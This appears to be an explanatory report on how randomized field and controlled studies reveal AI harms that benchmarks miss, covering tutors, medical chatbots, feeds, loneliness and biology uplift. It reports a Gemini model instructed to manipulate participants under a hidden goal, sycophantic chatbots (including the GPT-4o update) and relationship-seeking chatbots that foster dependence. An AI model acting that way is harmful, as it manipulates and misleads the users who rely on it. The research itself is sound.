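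Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that changes to people's feeds "did not reduce polarization". This finding is about removing an algorithm that people had already been using, so it can't show whether the algorithm had influenced their politics in earlier years, for example by leading them to accounts they still followed.

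That explanation fits the results from X, but the experiments also took place on different platforms in different years. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* adds that three months may be too short to change polarization. It also points out that the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could influence the posts that reached participants. This interference would make the two groups more alike.

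The algorithm also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not mention these changes in their paper. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and readers could assume this described Facebook's usual algorithm.

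Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after November 3. If the emergency changes caused all of this fall, lasted until the end of the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the usual algorithm would have shown a share of untrustworthy content about 32% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. The emergency changes would then explain only part of the difference between the feeds.

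This calculation is rough. The 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden a larger fall. The two papers also define untrustworthy content differently, one by ratings of news outlets and the other by reports against the users who posted it.

Guess and colleagues replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published their paper. They had already acknowledged in the paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency changes, while Meta said it had been open about them.

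The randomized comparison was still valid, but Facebook's algorithm had emergency settings for part of the study, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of replacing the algorithm that Facebook used at other times.

### Testing students without their AI tutor

To find out whether people learn less when they use an AI system, researchers need to test them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023 they randomly assigned classes to practise maths with one of two AI tutors or with only their books and notes.

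Both tutors used GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor was given the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. After practising, every student took an exam on similar problems without help. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

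| Group | Practice score | Difference from no AI | Exam score without AI | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | | 32 | |
| GPT Base | 42 | +48% | 27 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | +127% | 32 | −1% |

If the school had measured only practice scores, both tutors would have looked successful. Given the standard errors, GPT Base lowered exam scores by somewhere between 3% and 30%. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 7%, so its safeguards removed most of the harm but perhaps not all of it.

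GPT Base gave the correct answer only about half the time, so it might have taught students the wrong methods. But on problems where it made more logical errors, students did worse in practice but not clearly worse on the exam. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students asked for answers instead of working them out, which a more accurate model would not fix.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam, so a survey would have missed the harm.

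The exam took place at the end of the same 90-minute session, so it measured how much students learned from practising, but not how long the difference lasted or whether students lost skills they already had.

### Follow-up trials in 2026

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, waited about a week before testing students. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used the same maths program with or without an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised, a marginally significant result. They did no better on the matching exercise from a topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice.

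*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports a much longer trial in Taipei, where students had an AI tutor during a five-month programming course. An algorithm chose practice problems to suit each student in one half of the group, while the other half worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. But everyone had the AI tutor, so the trial can't show whether students learned more or less than they would have without it.

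Chung and colleagues equate the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial, which covered two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions. Other grades kept their usual teaching, which often included practice software without a conversational AI. The program raised scores by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, similar to the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

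This is weak evidence about dependence because students didn't use the tutor much. In the second year, the median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised.

The trial also illustrates two difficulties with long studies. Oreopoulos and Low assigned students to groups by grade, so students could change groups when they moved up a year. A quarter of the second year's control group had used the program in the first year. If they still benefited from it, the second-year comparison would understate the program's effect.

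The other difficulty was that students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by the final term 40% of the sample no longer attended. Analyzing only those who remained would have excluded many of the students the program had helped most, so the researchers included everyone in the analysis.

Even so, they could not tell whether the first year's gains lasted through the summer, because the gains were only about 0.02 standard deviations and the estimate for the following autumn had a standard error of 0.03.

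### Doctors who get used to AI

Experienced workers may also lose a skill when AI performs part of it for them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

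This is an observational before-and-after comparison, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall. The mix of patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, and the study had no centres without AI to show whether detection rates were falling generally. It would also be surprising for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a fifth of their detection rate in just three months.

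If the doctors did lose skill, comparing colonoscopies with and without AI after its introduction would exaggerate its benefit. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is 2.9 points higher than the 22.4% without it in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how much the estimated effect can depend on whether the comparison group has already been exposed to AI.

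In a randomized trial, researchers could give AI to some doctors for six months and withhold it from others, then ask all of them to examine the same recorded colonoscopies without AI. This would measure unassisted skill without taking the AI away during a real patient's examination.

### Long holdouts, withdrawals and staggered starts

A company can detect slow effects by keeping a holdout group for a year or more and estimating the effect separately for each month. Suppose an assistant raises the rate of some bad outcome by 0.01 percentage points in its first month and by another 0.01 points each month after that. If the outcome had the same 2% base rate as in the earlier example, that example's 1% holdout from 20 million users could reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 points in a month's figures. The harm would take about nine months to grow that large. In the meantime, the analyst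 has to keep following people who stop using the product.

A holdout shows the total effect of the deployment so far. To find out how much of it would remain if the system disappeared, the operator has to withdraw the system from a random subset of users. Adding a group that starts late gives four groups, here with invented results for the radiologists:

| Group | First year | Second year | Tumours missed in second year |
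|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Off | Off | 5% |
| Late start | Off | On | 3% |
| Withdrawn | On | Off | 7% |
| Continuous | On | On | 4% |

The withdrawn group misses 2 points more than the group that never had the AI, and this difference is the lasting loss of skill. Compared with the group that never had the AI, the late starters miss 2 points fewer and the continuous users only 1 point fewer, so the AI's benefit halves in the second year of use.

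Staggered start dates help identify why an effect changes over time. A novelty effect fades as people get used to a system, for example once their initial curiosity wears off. An effect can also grow as people learn to use the system well. Without the late starters, the hospital couldn't tell whether the benefit shrank because of longer use or because something else changed in the second year, such as the AI model or the patients. The late starters and continuous users face the same conditions that year, so the difference between them comes from how long they have had the AI.

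The Khanmigo trial allows a rough comparison of this kind. In the trial's second year, students assigned to the program for the first time gained an estimated 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for students in their second year of assignment. This difference is consistent with a fading effect, but Oreopoulos and Low treat it as exploratory because it comes from a smaller, selected group of students.

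People may perform badly in the first few days after losing a tool because their routine is disrupted, and some may later regain the skills they lost. Testing them several times after withdrawal would help separate a brief disruption from a lasting loss of skill. On X, randomly returning some newly exposed users to the chronological feed would show directly whether their opinions changed back.

### Forecasting from early measures

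Organizations often can't wait years for a result, so analysts may try to predict the long-run effect from early measures. They use past data to learn how an early measure S, such as a score after one month, relates to the outcome they care about. If h(S) is the average later outcome among people with a given value of S, then

predicted long-run effect = average h(S) with the system − average h(S) without it

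When S combines several early measures, economists call the prediction a surrogate index. The method requires these measures to capture the system's entire effect on the later outcome, so that people with the same value of S go on to have the same average outcome with or without the system. The relationship between S and the later outcome in the past data must also hold for the people in the new study.

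The Turkish experiment shows how badly this can fail. Suppose a school had noticed that, among students without AI, each 10 extra points in practice was associated with 5 extra points on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 14 points, so the school would have predicted a 7-point rise in exam scores. Exam scores actually fell by 5 points. For GPT Tutor, the school would have predicted an 18-point rise, but exam scores barely changed.

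The prediction fails because practice scores are a different measure of learning when an AI supplies the answers. A student who scores 60 with GPT Base's help may have learned less than one who scores 60 alone. Part of the relationship between practice and exam scores in the past data would also reflect ability, since able students do well on both. An AI tutor can raise practice scores without making students more able.

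Early measures are better when they track the mechanism of the suspected harm more closely. For loss of skill, this means testing people without the AI. For a social media feed, it could mean recording which accounts people start to follow, as well as how much time they spend on the site.

Analysts can also test their forecasts on past experiments that tracked people long enough to measure the long-run effect. Accurate forecasts for 20 changes to a website's layout are some reason to trust the method for another layout change, but much less reason to trust it for a chatbot that people ask for personal advice. A company that relies on early measures for a new kind of system should still keep a small long-term holdout to check the forecast.

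### When the model changes during the study

The longer a study runs, the more likely the AI is to change. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study when a model that had been willing to run code began refusing more requests. The model's name was the same, but the earlier version was no longer available.

If everyone with access gets the update at the same time, the study estimates the average effect across versions. Suppose an AI tool raises the error rate by 2 points for four months, then lowers it by 1 point for the last two months, after an update. The six-month estimate is (4 × 2 − 2 × 1)/6 = +1 point. This correctly summarizes those six months, but neither version raised errors by 1 point, and an organization considering the current version would wrongly conclude that it raises errors.

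Recording when each version was in use lets analysts estimate the effect separately for each period. In this example they would find +2 points and then −1. They still could not be sure that the update caused the improvement, because users had also gained four months of experience.

The Khanmigo trial had a change of this kind on January 29, 2026, between two of the study's terms, when Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically instead of only when students clicked on it. The program's estimated effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the term before the change and 0.07 in the term after it. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the new design helped. Message records also show no detectable change in how often students used the tutor.

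Freezing the AI system's version for the whole study prevents updates from changing the effect being measured. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers secure access to fixed versions without releasing them to the public. Researchers should record the version of the whole system, including its standing instructions, safety filters and connected tools, because a change to any of them can alter the results. The effect of a frozen model can still change, since users may get better at working with it.

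If a study freezes the system for two years, nobody else may be using that version by the end. An organization with enough users can keep a random group on the old version while a second group receives updates. Comparing both with a third group that doesn't have the system can reveal any harm the two versions share.

Researchers who can't freeze a system can send it the same set of test requests every week and save the replies. If it normally refuses about 4 of 200 requests and one week refuses 30, the system has probably changed, even if the developer has announced nothing. An offline benchmark works well for this, but only if researchers can query the system directly.

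Outsiders have a harder time tracking a social media feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their experiment without their knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register significant algorithm changes the way researchers preregister experiments, so a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily change its algorithm to improve its public image. They call for platforms to disclose major changes consistently, which would at least let researchers say which version of the system their estimate describes.

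## How reliably field studies catch harms that benchmarks miss

Several research groups have tested AI systems both offline and with people, and the two kinds of test often disagree. Some of these were field studies, and others were controlled studies in which researchers set the task. A controlled study can show that a benchmark misses something important, but not how often the problem occurs in real use.

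### Chatbots for medical advice

The most detailed comparison comes from a controlled, Oxford-led trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

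The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and used another model to simulate the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
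|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 61% | 57% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | Under 45% |
| Control group | 45% to 48% (implied) | No significant difference from people using the models |

The people with chatbots were therefore worse at naming relevant conditions than people without them, although the chatbots did very well alone.

The transcripts show how the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users then had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that users finally listed. The models were also inconsistent. Two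 users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. How often simulated patients succeeded at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

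The trial is limited as evidence of harm because no participant was ill and the chatbots did not significantly change which action people chose. An answer also counted as correct if any condition it listed was correct, so the models may have scored better without users because they gave longer lists. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues point out that higher benchmark scores would not show that they do, because the models they tested already scored highly.

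### Counting manipulative messages

Developers can test a model for manipulation by counting how often it uses tactics such as appeals to fear. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) examined whether that count predicts the model's effect on people. The Google DeepMind team ran nine controlled studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

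Participants gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, or read cards that favored one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without telling it to use such tactics, and told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by donating part of their bonus.

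In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. A test that counted tactics would have rated the instructed version more than three times as manipulative, although it was not detectably more persuasive.

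For investments, instructing the model to manipulate people made them more likely to strengthen an existing belief, but not significantly more likely to reverse one or to stake their own money. For supplements, the instruction did lead to more reversals. The frequency of manipulative tactics therefore did not consistently predict their effect on people. The evidence for this is weaker outside public policy, because the researchers counted tactics only for that subject. For the others, the comparison assumes that the instruction had a similar influence on the model's messages.

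Some tactics may backfire. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged other groups. These are correlations, though, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The measured effect also includes honest persuasion, and the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Counting manipulative tactics can be useful, since people may object to manipulation even when it fails, but the count can't replace measuring what people later believe and do.

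### A toxicity filter that made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week field experiment in which an AI content filter did its job well but appears to have harmed its users. The 664 participants received a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. For a random group, it hid posts and comments that an AI classifier scored as toxic. The classifier predicts what share of people would call a text toxic, so an offline test would compare its scores with people's labels. Even a perfect result on that test would not show how users feel once the posts are hidden.

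Filtering raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.25) and loneliness by 0.34. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from people users know or care about, so hiding them also removes social contact. In line with this, the effect was larger among people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero among people who mostly used Reddit.

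Hiding a matching share of non-toxic posts at random from part of the control group had no effect on mental health, so gaps in the feed are unlikely to have caused the harm. Treated users were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so their expectations probably don't explain the harm either.

The size of the effect is less certain. A study with this standard error has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, so if the true effect were much smaller, only an exaggerated estimate would have reached significance. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the scales rose by 12 percentage points, which is surprisingly large because moving everyone by 0.15 standard deviations on a bell-shaped scale would push at most about 6% of people over a given cutoff. The harm may be concentrated among people near the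 cutoffs, or chance may have inflated the figure.

### Loneliness and dependence

Randomized trials of chatbots and loneliness have reached different results partly because they make different comparisons. The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

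Participants who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. These are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk, and those who were getting lonelier may have talked more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

The study also reports that people assigned to voice were less lonely than people assigned to text, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But voice increased that time, from 4.4 minutes a day to about 6. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bring back the confounding that randomization removed.

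A shorter trial from Google DeepMind has the same gap. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots used personal information. The paper attributes changes in how close people felt to the AI mainly to repeated exposure, not to personalization. Every participant had repeated exposure, so that conclusion relies on a before-and-after comparison.

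*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults used versions of a chatbot whose internal activity had been adjusted to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People with a relationship-seeking version felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Their emotional health was no different, with a narrow interval of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations.

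About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The evidence is borderline, because the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

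This trial also shows how a short test can mislead a developer. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

A sycophantic style may affect how people feel about their friends and family. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, though the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. This is evidence of harm compared with a neutral chatbot, but not compared with no chatbot. The conversations were also about choices that may have been unwise,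 where flattery is most likely to matter.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, with three weeks of playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. If the two groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller harm.

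The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran from May to July 2026 and assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so this was a field experiment on everyday use rather than companionship.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. People also had more contact with others in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of asking AI. Two weeks after the experiment, those who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

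If the result is right, good answers can cause harm because each one removes a reason to talk to somebody. Scoring the answers would not reveal this harm. But the evidence is fragile. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting for dropout, but reweighting helps only if the people who left resembled those who stayed and shared the characteristics used. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. Participants knew they were giving it up, so some may have expected to feel better.

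None of these trials lasted more than a few weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. The study was not randomized, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned.

### When the benchmark sounds a false alarm

Benchmarks can also suggest a danger that a trial with people does not confirm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The result raised fears that AI could help a novice make a virus.

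*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, using a controlled laboratory trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

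Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

However, nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of finishing. AI may also have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help.

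The trial cost $1.9 million and ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. The whole project occupied four people for over a year. Benchmarks can also be expensive. METR puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark at $2.9 million, but researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model almost immediately.

A trial can also understate what AI makes possible. METR notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, although a photograph might have helped them find a mistake, so more practiced users might have gained more.

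Smaller trials are even harder to interpret. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory on a simpler task. Within two attempts, four of the five people with AI finished it, compared with three of the five without. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, and the task was easy enough that AI had little room to make a difference.

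### The record, case by case

The table sets these studies beside four cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Setting | What the offline test indicated | What people's outcomes showed | Why the harm was caught or missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Field | Good scores, with no specific test for sycophancy | Users approved and returned more often | Missed: the A/B test recorded approval |
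| AI Consult, Kenya | Field | Reviewers judged 92% of sampled red alerts safe and appropriate | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure | Unknown: too few patients to detect rare harms |
| X's feed algorithm | Field | No test reported | Switching it on moved some political views | Caught: researchers switched it on as well as off |
| GPT Base maths tutor | Field (school) | Correct answers about half the time | Better practice scores, worse exam scores | Caught: students took the exam without AI |
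| Medical chatbots | Controlled | Named a relevant condition 95% of the time | Users did worse than the control group | Caught: real people had to use the advice |
| Manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro | Controlled | Over three times as many tactics with instructions to manipulate | Often no difference in effect | Caught: researchers measured beliefs and choices as well as tactics |
| Toxicity filter | Field | The classifier predicts which posts people call toxic | More anxiety and depression | Caught: researchers measured mental health |
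| Everyday ChatGPT use | Field | No test reported | Less loneliness after two weeks without AI | Caught, tentatively: researchers asked about life outside the chatbot |
| AI help for novice biologists | Controlled | Better than most experts | No significant gain on the core tasks | Probable false alarm, but the interval is wide |

Unlike the GPT-4o test, the designs that caught a harm all measured something beyond the quality of the AI's output or the user's approval of it.

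### Why nobody can compute a detection rate

It is tempting to count the rows and conclude that studies with people catch most harms. A detection rate would be

harms caught ÷ (harms caught + harms missed),

and nobody knows the second number in the denominator. A harm that nobody measured usually leaves no record. The GPT-4o failure is in the table only because users noticed the flattery and complained. If studies had caught six harms and missed two known ones, the rate would appear to be 75%. If they had also missed 20 that nobody has noticed, it would be 21%.

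The published cases are a selected sample too. Researchers tend to study systems they already suspect of causing harm, and a surprising harm makes a more interesting paper than an uneventful deployment. But companies may withhold unfavorable results, which would make harms look rarer than they are.

Analysts can compute the chance that a particular study would detect a particular harm of a given size. An organization could check that figure by giving a small random group of users a version with a known, minor fault, such as slower replies, and seeing whether its usual analysis detects it. That would test the statistics and the data, but not whether the organization had thought to measure the right harms.

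### Project Mercury

Court filings against Meta describe Project Mercury, an experiment whose results the company did not publish. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using its products. The Jakarta Post (2025) names both Facebook and Instagram, while Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) mentions only Facebook.

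According to internal Meta documents quoted in filings from a lawsuit by US school districts, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then ended the research and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage of the company. Some staff disagreed. One wrote, according to Firstpost, that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette companies that hid evidence of harm.

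Meta responded that the study was flawed, according to Fast Company. Spokesperson Andy Stone said the company was disappointed that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe social media is bad for them may report feeling better after quitting because they expect to.

This objection is reasonable and applies equally to the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT. But possible bias doesn't show that there was no effect, and it was a reason to run a better study. Published experiments found effects in the same direction as Mercury. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite one in which four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and another, conducted before the 2020 US election, in which emotional state improved by about 0.06. Participants' expectations may have biased these results too. Outsiders cannot judge how strong Mercury's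 evidence was without its sample size, estimates and dropout figures.

### What outside researchers can get

Researchers can run some experiments without a company's permission. The toxicity filter and the block on AI assistants both worked through browser extensions, and the X experiment used a setting the platform already offered. Participants can also share their own records, as 326 people did with their ChatGPT usage data in the follow-up to the deactivation trial. But a desktop browser extension can't change what people see in a phone app, and with any of these methods, researchers still can't see the results of a company's own tests.

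For those, outsiders have mostly needed an invitation, such as the one MIT had from OpenAI, or a court order. The plaintiffs suing Meta learned about Mercury from documents the company had to hand over in the lawsuit.

Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has also allowed researchers approved by a national regulator to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to people in the EU. The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data they can request. This could reveal a study like Mercury, but researchers have to know enough about a company's data to ask for the right thing. The law also doesn't require a company to run a test, and it covers an AI product only if the product is part of a service that the European Commission has designated as very large.

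### Harms that suit these methods, and harms that don't

Randomized studies work best for fairly common harms that appear within weeks or months and that researchers can measure in each person. Examples include lower exam scores, poor understanding of symptoms and worse anxiety. For such harms, a study with a few hundred or a few thousand people can be far more useful than another benchmark.

Detecting rare harms takes many more people. Suppose 0.07% of people would have a mental health crisis during the study without a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that the same share of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 33,000 people per group, but the chatbot trials above had at most about 2,000 people using AI for several weeks. A large company could run a study of that size, while outsiders have to rely on case reports.

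A diffuse harm affects each person only slightly. A study needs about 6,300 people per group to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations, though adjusting for earlier scores can reduce that number. Yet a change that small can matter across a population. If 10% of people are above the cutoff for a disorder on a bell-shaped scale, moving everyone up by 0.05 standard deviations raises the share to about 10.9%. Among 100 million users, that is about 900,000 more people.

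Some harms would also spread to the control group, for instance if constant agreement from chatbots changed what people in general expect from their friends. Researchers would then need to compare whole communities, but few communities are now without AI.

Waiting for a field study of the most severe harms would be a mistake, because researchers can't ethically give an AI model to a random half of would-be attackers and count the attacks. They can only study safe substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did, and newer models may be available by the time they finish. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts, not just novices, would be even harder.

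In these cases a developer has to act on benchmarks, expert tests and laboratory trials, even though they may exaggerate the danger. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and frustrates legitimate users, but the developer can relax it later, whereas nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. METR advises companies to build and refine safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards can take months to develop.
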